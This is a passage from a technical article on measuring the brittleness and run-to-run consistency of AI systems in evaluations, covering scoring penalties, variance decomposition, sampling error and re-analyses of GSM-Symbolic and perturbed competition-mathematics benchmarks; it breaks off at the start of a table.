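where *S* is the average similarity between the sets of tools used in each pair of runs. The similarity of a pair is the number of tools used in both runs divided by the number used in either. Suppose four runs use a loading tool, a filter and a plotting tool, and the fifth skips the plot. Six of the ten pairs match completely and four have a similarity of two-thirds, so *S* is 0.87 and the agent loses about 0.07.

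The deduction for numerical output, apart from a tiny tolerance, is

0.5 × min(1, *V* ÷ 0.25),

where *V* is here the largest variance across runs of any single number in the output. In one task, the agent looks for a heartbeat in each channel of a recording and marks the channel as usable or unusable. If one run in five disagrees with the others about one channel, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the deduction is 0.32. The agent loses the same 0.32 if that run disagrees about every channel, because the formula uses only the largest variance.

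This rule can also lower an agent's score when its work improves. Suppose an agent produces identical output in five runs and gets a mark of 0.5 in each, so its final score is 0.5. If it corrects several channels in one run and raises that mark to 0.9, its average rises to 0.58, but the 0.32 deduction for inconsistency lowers its final score to 0.26, before any deduction for tools.

The specialised agent scored 0.79 overall, compared with 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.14 for GPT-5-nano, the model the specialised agent runs on. Deductions account for some of the gap. On the task of finding sudden spikes in real recordings, Claude Sonnet 5's final score was 0.00, but the standard error of its marks before deductions was 0.17. The standard error of five non-negative marks cannot exceed their average, so the model must have averaged at least 0.17 before deductions. A reader who saw only the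 zero would conclude that it had failed every run completely. On artificial recordings with known spikes, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.77 and the specialised agent scored 0.67.

Whether an evaluator should deduct points when an agent uses different tools across runs depends on the work. An agent that reaches the right answer by two valid routes has made no mistake. Rabanser and colleagues include similarity of actions in their consistency score because varying sequences are harder to audit, but they suggest that evaluators may leave it out for open-ended creative work. The general-purpose models in the neuroimaging benchmark also had only a few broad tools, such as running Python code or shell commands. With so few tools, a small difference lowers the similarity score a lot. A run that uses only Python and a run that uses both Python and shell commands have a similarity of only one-half.

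### A mathematics contest that ran entries twice

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize, a 2026 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, reportedly used a simpler rule. The organisers ran each final entry twice and gave half credit for any problem it solved in only one of the runs. That sounds like a penalty for inconsistency, but it is ordinary average accuracy. A system that solves a problem with probability *p* in each run can expect

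*p*² + ½ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

Systems A and B would both score 90%. To penalise inconsistency, the organisers would have had to give less than half credit for one success in two attempts. If they gave a quarter, a problem that a system solves half the time would earn 37.5% of the credit on average instead of 50%.

Running an entry twice reduces the influence of luck. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, submitted one unchanged system 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42 out of 50, with an average of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. A prompt that told the model to start by writing code looked like an improvement when it scored 41, but it scored 38 and 34 on the next two attempts. Averaging two independent runs of the unchanged system would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.2. Nitarach estimates that a single run has a 5.6% chance of reaching 42. On the same assumptions,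 a two-run average has about a 1.2% chance.

Luck matters more in a contest because the prize goes to the highest score, not the highest expected score. In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), one of the entrants, argues that erratic systems won for this reason. He estimates that if 200 people entered an erratic system, about four would reach 45 points, while a steadier system with a higher average would have almost no chance of doing so.

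Part of the variation came from the time limit. Entries had five hours for 50 problems and received them one at a time in random order, so choosing how long to spend on each was a gamble. Nakago suggests showing all the problems at the start, and perhaps accepting several answers to each problem with a stated confidence. Those changes would reduce the role of luck, whereas a deduction for inconsistency would only discourage erratic entries.

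### Choosing a rule

The scores in the table are expected values for families of four, and λ is 1 where it applies.

| Rule | System A | System B | What it rewards | Can solving more lower the score? | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus λ standard deviations | 90% | 74.8% | Accuracy with little variation within families | Yes, if λ is above 1/√(*k* − 1) | With a small λ and families of fixed size |
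| Average minus λ variances | 90% | 83% | The same, with a milder penalty | No, if λ is at most 1 | When partial success deserves some credit |
| Relative drop (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | Equal accuracy on originals and variants | Yes, if the new successes are on originals | To measure the effect of a perturbation, with flips counted separately |
| Capped ratio | 1 | About 0.98 | Accuracy on variants at least as high as on originals | Yes, if the new successes are on originals | To compare several kinds of disturbance, with accuracy alongside |
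| Outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)² | 1 | 0.73 | The same result every time, right or wrong | Yes, while the system solves less than half | Only alongside accuracy |
| Average of the worst half | 90% | 80.2% | Success on unfavourable variants | No | When bad wordings matter but some variants may be faulty |
| Harmonic mean across families | 0% | Usually about 86% | Having no very bad family | No | For speeds and rates, with a limit on the cost of one bad result |
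| Deductions for tools and output | Not applicable | Not applicable | The same procedure and numbers in every run | Yes | When people must audit or reproduce the procedure |
| Half credit for one success in two runs | 90% | 90% | Average accuracy | No | To reduce luck in a contest |

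## Telling brittleness from difficulty and chance

A system can lose points under any of these rules without being brittle. The variants may be harder than the originals, the system may have been unlucky, or the evaluator may have chosen the questions in a way that makes a lower score likely. To rule these out, the evaluator needs to know how much the score would have changed without any rewording.

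### Three layers of variation

Suppose a system attempts every variant many times. Its results will differ between families, between variants of one family, and between runs of one variant. Romanou and colleagues give a formula that separates these layers. Let *q* be the share of runs that succeed on a variant, *f* the average of *q* within a family, and *p* the average over the whole test. Each run is marked 0 or 1, so the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and

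*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *f* across families + average variance of *q* within families + average of *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term reflects how hard the families are for this system, the second reflects brittleness, and the third reflects chance. The table shows a test with four families of two variants each.

| Family | Success on variant 1 | Success on variant 2 | Family average | Variance between variants | Variance between runs |
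|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Pencils | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Trains | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The variance of the four family averages is 0.125. Adding the two averages in the last row to this gives a total variance of 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5, as expected. Half of the total variance comes from difficulty, a quarter from brittleness and a quarter from chance. Only the pencil family shows any brittleness, although the system has the same average on the train family.

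Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply this split at two levels, between questions and within them, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide from the US standards institute, NIST. NIST's summary of the guide, *New Report*, gives an example in which models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the validity task, results on the penguin task were steadier within any single question but varied more between questions.

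Shares of variance from different studies are hard to compare. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's scores to changes in the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) puts the figure at 2.7% for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Messing's figure describes the uncertainty in an average score, where gains and losses on single questions largely cancel out. Messing also varied only the instructions around each question, not the question itself.

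### Why one run per variant is not enough

With one run per variant, the pencil family always produces one right and one wrong answer, but the train family also does so half the time.

The single-run results also distort the shares. The variance within families would average about 0.094 in this example, 50% higher than the true figure for brittleness. The rest of the chance variation would look like difficulty, because the system sometimes gets both train questions right and sometimes both wrong.

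Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance on the variant scores but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on every run, whatever the wording. After five runs of each variant, the variant scores will still have a standard deviation of about 13 points. To correct for this, an evaluator can estimate the variance between runs, divide it by the number of runs per variant, and subtract the result from the observed variance between variants.

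Turning off random word choice doesn't fully separate brittleness from chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* explains that a model's answers can still differ because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. More seriously, this setting can make chance look like brittleness. If a model has a 52% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly in one wording and a 48% chance in another, the wording hardly matters. But if the model always picks the likelier answer, it will be right every time in the first wording and wrong every time in the second.

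*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar example in which removing the randomness triples the variance between questions, and advises against changing the randomness setting just to reduce noise. But if users will get the system with randomness turned off, they will see the flips too, so the evaluator should test it that way.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured how often single runs mislead. The study compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model on 2,000 questions, with ten runs of each, and counted a change as reliable if it was too large to attribute to noise. A single run with randomness turned off showed 329 flips between the versions, 83 of which were not reliable changes, and missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes. Although the study varied the model rather than the wording, an evaluator who compares two wordings using single runs faces the same problem.

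Chance affects some scores more than others. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the output and repeated runs for 11%. For the quantity of output, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated runs for 34%.

### Sampling error within and across families

Even a perfectly fair set of variants is only a sample. If a system answers *n* independent questions with accuracy *p*, the standard error of its score is

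√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

An accuracy of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%. If the evaluator tests 100 original questions and 100 variants of other questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, and a drop of 8 points could be due to chance.

Variants of one original are not independent. A system that can't work with percentages will fail every version of a percentage problem, so the fourth failure adds little information. If each family has *k* variants and the marks within a family have a correlation of *r*, the standard error is larger than the formula suggests by a factor of

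√(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 400 answers at 90% accuracy, the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points. That is right for System B, whose failures are unrelated, but System A's results within a family are identical, so its true standard error is 3 points. For a system halfway between them, with a within-family correlation of 0.5, it is 2.4 points. Adding families would reduce this much more than raising the number of variants per family from four to 50, which would lower it only to 2.1, although the simple formula would give 0.4.

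Miller reports the size of this correction for real tests. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, so the versions of each problem form a group much like a task family. The standard error was 0.86 points when its 2,500 questions were treated as independent, and 1.62 after allowing for these groups. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

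Resampling whole families gives the interval without a formula. From a test with 100 families, a program draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every variant and run of each family it draws, calculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This works for all-correct scores and for most of the deductions in the previous section. System A's all-correct score of 90 has a margin of about 6 points either way, and System B's 66 has a margin of about 9.

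A *mixed-effects model* estimates the effect of the perturbation directly. In its simplest form,

log(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × *variant* + *u*,

where *variant* is 0 for an original and 1 for a changed version. The number *u* differs from family to family and stands for how easy each one is, so *b* measures the change in the odds of success after allowing for the family. Długosz and colleagues used this model to re-analyse GSM-Symbolic, where it found a significant change for only eight of 20 models. They then added a term for the size of the numbers, to separate harder arithmetic from the other effects of new values.

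This simple form assumes that the perturbation shifts the odds equally in every family. If it greatly lowers the odds in a few families and doesn't affect the rest, the interval for *b* can be too narrow. Długosz and colleagues addressed this by refitting the model on 2,000 resampled sets of whole families. Keller and colleagues also favour mixed-effects models, which can give more precise estimates than simple averages if their assumptions hold.

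### Where to spend extra runs

Studies of evaluation budgets appear to conflict on whether repeated runs are worthwhile. Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed number of MMLU queries and found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the queries on new questions first, then on new prompts once the questions ran out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging over repeated runs often makes comparisons much more precise.

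Messing and Wang differ because they were estimating different things. Messing estimated the accuracy of models over a broad field, where the choice of questions is the largest source of error. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, so most of the differences in difficulty cancelled out, usually leaving chance within the runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two separately reported scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

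A test for brittleness is closer to Wang's case, because it compares variants within a family. It needs at least two runs per variant to estimate how much of the difference between variants is due to chance, and many more to attribute failures to a particular wording. A variant that succeeds 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

### The worst of many variants

Chance makes a system's lowest score across variants look too low, and the effect grows with the number of variants. For example, if a system has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly and the evaluator tests it on several rewordings of a 100-question test, its lowest score will probably fall below 90% by chance alone.

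| Rewordings of the test | Expected lowest score | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 86% | 93% |
| 10 | 85% | 94% |
| 20 | 84% | 95% |
| 50 | 83% | 96% |

An evaluator who tries 20 rewordings of a test could report an 11-point gap between the best and worst wording by chance, even if wording has no effect. This bias is stronger when the evaluator picks the worst result for each question.

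*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on an average of about 20 rewordings per problem, with one run of each. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the original GSM8K problems, but it solved both the original and every rewording for only 38.2% of problems. Chance alone could produce a drop this large, since a system with an independent 93.4% chance of success on each attempt would have only about a 38% chance of getting even 14 attempts all right.

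Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lost far more correct answers than they gained, and concluded that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Chance would produce this pattern too. A system with 90% accuracy can lose 90 correct answers per 100 questions but gain only ten. If it had an independent 90% chance of answering each of 20 rewordings of a question correctly, it would fail at least one rewording of about 79 of the 90 questions it had solved, and correctly answer at least one rewording of all ten it had missed.

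Their evidence about kinds of rewording is more convincing. The models largely agreed on which kinds cost the most correct answers, and the differences between broad categories were larger than in any of 2,000 random reshufflings of the labels. Random errors would not line up this way, so the changes do matter. But some of them, such as removing content or adding ambiguity, might simply make a problem harder, so the agreement doesn't show that the models are brittle.

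*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a good control for this bias. Its method, MASTER, searches for rewordings that make a model fail. For comparison, the researchers ran each original question as many times as MASTER had queried the model and counted how often those repeats produced a failure. Repeating the original raised the failure rate, but MASTER raised it further on both models and both datasets. The researchers then ran each failing variant five more times, and the failure rate stayed high.

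### Questions chosen for their results

That second check matters because a model may fail a variant once by chance. Results chosen for being unusually good or bad tend to move back towards the average on a retest, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 questions and a 50% chance of solving each of another 500. It will solve about 700 of the 1,000. If an evaluator keeps only those 700 and asks them again, word for word, the system will solve about 530, or 76%. An evaluator who reworded the questions first might blame the rewording for the 24-point drop. The system will also solve about 57% of the 300 questions it failed if it tries them again, so harmless rewordings of those questions would seem to improve its performance greatly.

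A perturbation can make a system fail only on questions it could already solve, so an evaluator may want to start with solved questions. This is safe if the evaluator uses one set of runs to choose the questions and a new set to measure accuracy on the originals. The drop is then the accuracy on the new runs of the originals minus the accuracy on the variants.

Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama versions shows how strong such effects can be. Among questions that the old version had solved at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it had solved at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes the direction of these changes to regression towards the middle. The selection of questions adds to the effect because the analysis left out questions that both versions always failed. A question on which the old version scored zero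 could therefore stay in only if the new version did better.

Choosing questions because one model failed them also distorts comparisons with other models. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots accuracy on these photographs against accuracy on the usual ImageNet test. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50. Less accurate models did little better than guessing, while scores rose steeply among more accurate ones. The bend comes from how the photographs were picked, but someone who saw only the scores might mistake it for a sudden gain in robustness.

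### Losing more than accuracy would predict

Taori and colleagues are known for a way to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, two models do worse on a changed test, one falling from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate there, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. Neither the final score nor the size of the drop shows which model is more robust, because more accurate models may ordinarily lose more, or less, than others.

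*Effective robustness* compares a model with others of the same accuracy. If *O* is accuracy on the originals and *V* is accuracy on the variants,

effective robustness = *V* − β(*O*),

where β(*O*) is the accuracy on the variants that an ordinary model with that value of *O* would be expected to reach. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line through the results of 78 standard models, after rescaling both accuracies. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model that scores 80% on the originals and 78% for one that scores 90%. The first model in their example then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −2.

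In tests of 204 image classifiers, accuracy on the usual test predicted accuracy on a newly collected one almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not raise accuracy on the new test above the predicted level. Training on larger and more varied collections of images sometimes did, but even the better results among accurate models were only 1 to 2 percentage points above it.

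High effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. Taori and colleagues also scored models on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. On one set of videos, models trained to resist deliberate tampering had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. They beat their predicted accuracy because their accuracy on the original test had fallen so far, which lowered the prediction. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a technique also raises accuracy on the changed test.

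Without a similar correction, brittleness penalties may mostly measure how hard a test is. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in how consistently models answered, across nine models and six datasets. They conclude that models will become consistent as they master each task and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring consistency separately.

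That conclusion goes too far for comparisons between similar models. The datasets ranged from film reviews to graduate-level science, so accuracy varied widely and was bound to explain a lot. Someone choosing between two models with nearly equal accuracy needs to know about the remaining differences, some of which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found to be large. Their results also show that a model's errors tend to fall on the same questions across configurations. On film reviews, models with 95 to 97% accuracy gave matching answers in all 24 configurations for 81 to 94% of questions, compared with the 33 to 54% expected if their errors had been independent.

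Effective robustness compares models only with each other. If every model in the comparison has memorised the same published questions, they will all lose accuracy on the variants, the fitted line will pass through their lowered scores, and each will have an effective robustness near zero. The plain accuracy drop would reveal the problem, so an evaluator needs both figures, along with human results or other evidence that the variants are no harder than the originals.

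### What to report

At a minimum, a report on brittleness should include the number of runs per variant, confidence intervals computed with the family as the unit, and the number of flips in each direction. It should also include the number of variants the evaluators tried, counting any they dropped.

Suppose a system solves 90 of 100 originals and 82 of their variants, with one run of each. If 15 answers flipped from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the 8-point drop runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the test has not shown that the variants lowered accuracy. The 22 flips might still suggest brittleness. To check, the evaluator can run the originals again and count the flips between the two identical tests. If there are 20, the rewording has added almost none, but if there are only two, run-to-run variation explains few of the 22 flips.

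## Mathematics problems with changed names, numbers and clauses

In October 2024, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, one of the most widely discussed tests of brittleness. They put new names, numbers and clauses into school arithmetic problems, saw scores fall, and inferred that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Other researchers have since re-analysed the results, repeated the tests on newer models and tried similar changes on competition problems, and several of the effects first reported now appear much smaller.

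### Apple's tests of 25 models

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each of their 100 GSM8K problems and arranged them into 50 question sets, each with one variant of every problem. They gave each model eight worked examples before every question and turned off random word selection where they could.

The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 22 had a lower average score on the variants than on the originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names left scores close to the originals, and changing the numbers lowered them further.

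Extra clauses lowered scores much more. When the researchers added two clauses to each problem, Phi-3.5-mini's average fell from 82.1% to 44.8%. Longer problems are harder for anyone, but a single irrelevant clause lowered some models' scores even further. Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not reasoning formally. In their view, a model searches for similar problems in its training data and copies the steps. They argued that changing a character's name would not affect how well a pupil who understood the mathematics did.

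### How far apart chance would put the best and worst sets

Suppose a model that averages 79.1% has the same chance of solving every question and answers each one independently. Its scores on sets of 100 questions would then have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve are about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, so chance alone would separate the model's best and worst sets by about 18 points.

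| | Gemma2-9B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 50 sets | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Standard deviation if all questions are equally hard | 4.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Expected gap between best and worst sets | 18 points | 17 points |
| Actual standard deviation | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Expected gap with that standard deviation | 13 points | 15 points |
| Reported gap | More than 12 points | About 15 points |

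The reported gaps are smaller than this simple model predicts. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) also found this in their re-analysis, and suggested that results on variants of the same problem are probably related. Every set contains a version of the same 100 problems, so a problem that the model always solves adds nothing to the spread. If Gemma2-9B's success rate instead varied between problems with a standard deviation of about 28 points, independent answers would produce exactly the spread it showed, and chance would account for the whole gap.

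"Chance" here mostly means which names and numbers ended up in which set, because a model with randomness turned off usually gives the same answer to the same text. Score differences between sets can therefore be due to chance and still reflect inconsistency. A system that handled all versions of a problem alike, as System A does, would get the same score on every set. Mirzadeh and colleagues make this point in a later version of their paper, arguing that someone who truly understands a question should get every version of it right.

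The gap between the best and worst sets is no larger than expected from the standard deviation, so it is not a separate finding. But the standard deviation does measure inconsistency. If it is *s*, written as a fraction, the chance that a model solves one variant of a problem and fails another is 2 × 100 × *s*². This is 18% for Gemma2-9B, 23% for Phi-3.5-mini and 7% for GPT-4o. Some of those differences will be slips on harder arithmetic.

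Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that scores spread out more as problems got longer, and took this as a sign that pattern matching was becoming harder. Ivanova and colleagues reply that the spread of any score grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. For Phi-3.5-mini, this effect would raise the standard deviation from 3.8 points to 5.0. It actually rose from 3.4 to 6.3, so falling accuracy seems to explain only part of the increase.

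### Whether new numbers lowered scores

Ivanova and colleagues tested each model's accuracy drop separately. Only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

Two of those four results may come from a mistake in Apple's published table. Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but the table gives them identical averages and standard deviations on the variants. The same is true of the two versions of Llama 3 8B. If someone copied one row's figures into the other, Gemma-7B's fall from 50% to 25.6% and Llama 3 8B's rise from 61% to 74.6% may not be real.

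The test that Ivanova and colleagues used could also miss real drops. It treats the originals as an independent sample of 100 questions, which gives a score of 87% a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A more sensitive test is to treat the originals as a 51st set and compare it with the other 50. Gemma2-9B's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the variants, while GPT-4o's is almost equal to its average. If the four models with suspect rows are excluded, six of the remaining 21 have original scores more than two standard deviations above their variant averages. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, although some of the 21 are versions of the same model.

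Długosz and colleagues found a significant change in eight of 20 open models in their mixed-effects analysis, again including Gemma2-9B. The drop therefore seems real for some of these models and too small to detect in the rest.

Memorised answers could cause such a drop, but so could larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues point to Apple's printed example of a template, a problem about toys. The original problem has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, while the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. They tested two models on additions of different sizes and estimated how often each would get all three of the problem's sums right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only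 0.8 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that arithmetic is a minor factor. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical solution has four equations, that difference would lower the share of error-free solutions by about 2 points, a quarter of the model's drop in accuracy.

The shift towards larger numbers extended beyond one template. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions. At the size where the sets differed most, the share of numbers below that size was 12 percentage points lower in the variants. When they allowed for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

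They also gave the eight models worked examples in four other formats, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a written solution. Five models no longer showed a significant change in any of the four. Phi-2's change persisted when it wrote in words but disappeared when it wrote programs, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. For Gemma2-9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. They describe these diagnoses as hypotheses. A change may also remain even if it is no longer significant.

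### Irrelevant clauses

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to the problems. Neither chance nor large numbers in the problems can explain this drop.

| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 points |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1% | 22.3% | 56.8 points |
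| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 points |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 points |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 points |

The headline figure of 65 points compares Phi-3-mini's 18% with its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test.

In one experiment, the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant clause. A model only had to repeat the method with new numbers, but most of the models tested did about as badly as they had without the examples.

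The printed examples differ in how clearly the models were wrong. In one, Liam buys school supplies, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, a plain error because the question gives current prices. In another, someone buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, a defensible answer to a strange question.

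Researchers ran a replication in March 2026 to measure how much of the drop came from ambiguity. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all lost accuracy, and the overall pattern closely matched Apple's.

The replicators then had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant. GPT-5.5, the stricter of the two, passed only 117 of the 945, or 12%. It passed a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the question, but failed a clause that mentioned a different price from the month before. On the clauses that passed, each model's accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was one of the models Apple originally tested, so its recovery cannot be due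 to better training, and it must already have been able to cope with clauses that were clearly irrelevant.

This result calls for caution because a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed with only 117 questions, although a drop of 30 points could not. The two judges also agreed poorly, with an agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus passed 36% of the clauses. If the 0.32 refers to the decision to keep or drop a clause, Opus must have kept nearly all the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the two differed mainly in strictness. The accuracy drop was indistinguishable from zero under either judge.

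The most serious problem is that the judges were language models. If models tend to treat last month's price as relevant, a model judge may label that clause ambiguous because it has the same weakness the test is meant to measure. Removing such clauses would then remove evidence of the weakness. A sensible pupil would probably ignore last month's price, just as Liam should ignore last year's. The replicators did not give the unfiltered questions to people, which would have settled how many are really ambiguous.

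Golsefid tested four models on the same 100 original problems, using irrelevant sentences that had passed a different set of automatic checks. The scores below give more weight to larger changes in the text.

| Model | Original problems | Reworded | With typos | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
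| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 47.2% | 72.9% |

GPT-4o-mini's score fell 21 points when problems included sentences that a judge had approved as irrelevant, so ambiguity may not explain every failure of the older models. But scores hardly changed for the two stronger models and for Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four. Typos badly hurt only Phi-4-mini. A model's sensitivity to one kind of change was therefore a poor predictor of its sensitivity to another.

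Better models were no more reliable when a changed clause made the problem impossible, for example by having Maya give away 30 pencils when she has only 24. Golsefid found that the first three models in the table objected to impossible premises only 7 to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. But when a problem left out essential information, all four models pointed this out at least 92% of the time.

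### New numbers in competition problems

School problems have become too easy to test strong models well, so researchers have made similar changes to competition mathematics. Huang and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence of memorisation. They altered problems from both the training and test sets of the MATH collection. A model that had memorised particular training problems should lose accuracy when those problems change, but not when unfamiliar ones do.

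| Model | Training half: original | Training half: simple edit | Test half: original | Test half: simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B closely fits this description. It solved about a third of the original training problems but only 7% after a simple edit, close to its score on problems from the test half. The other two small models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Since their scores on the test half did not fall, the edits cannot have made the problems much harder. OpenAI's o1-mini shows no sign of memorisation.

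The results for the stronger models in VAR-MATH are harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues tested four large models from 2025 on American competition problems with new numbers. All four solved every original AMC problem and averaged at least 98% on the variants. On the harder AIME problems, their averages fell by a few points.

| Model | AIME 2024: original | AIME 2024: variants | AIME 2025: original | AIME 2025: variants |
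|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8% | 82.3% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.1% | 80.1% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 87.5% | 82.7% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| o4-mini-high | 91.8% | 89.0% | 93.4% | 87.0% |

Every model lost more on the 2025 problems (6 to 7 points) than on the 2024 problems (3 to 5 points). Memorisation is an obvious possible explanation for the losses, because the original problems are public, but it should have lowered scores more on the 2024 problems, which had been public for a year longer. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a drop of 6 or 7 points equals about two problems. A few templates whose new numbers made the algebra messier could cause that drop in all four models.

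### Edits that need a new method

The edits by Huang and colleagues that ruled out the original method lowered every model's score.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Edit that needs a new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

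The simple edits made almost no difference to the three reasoning models at the top, so slightly unfamiliar text did not cause their lower scores. However, the new problems were harder by design, which must explain some of the lost points.

To estimate how often the models failed by reusing the old method, the researchers read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods that no longer applied. For o1-mini, 40% would be about 8 of the 16 points it lost, but with only 20 answers, its true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. These errors were more prominent in stronger models because those models made fewer ordinary mistakes.

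Showing a model the original problem and its solution helped when the same method still worked, but it could hurt when a small change ruled that method out, because the model could miss the change. The researchers barred the models from running code, since a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems. The score of a model with a code tool might therefore drop much less in practice.

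### Scrambled competition problems

The largest recent accuracy losses come from the scrambled AIME problems of the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. Golikov and colleagues report each model's average loss across their 13 changes to the problems.

| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
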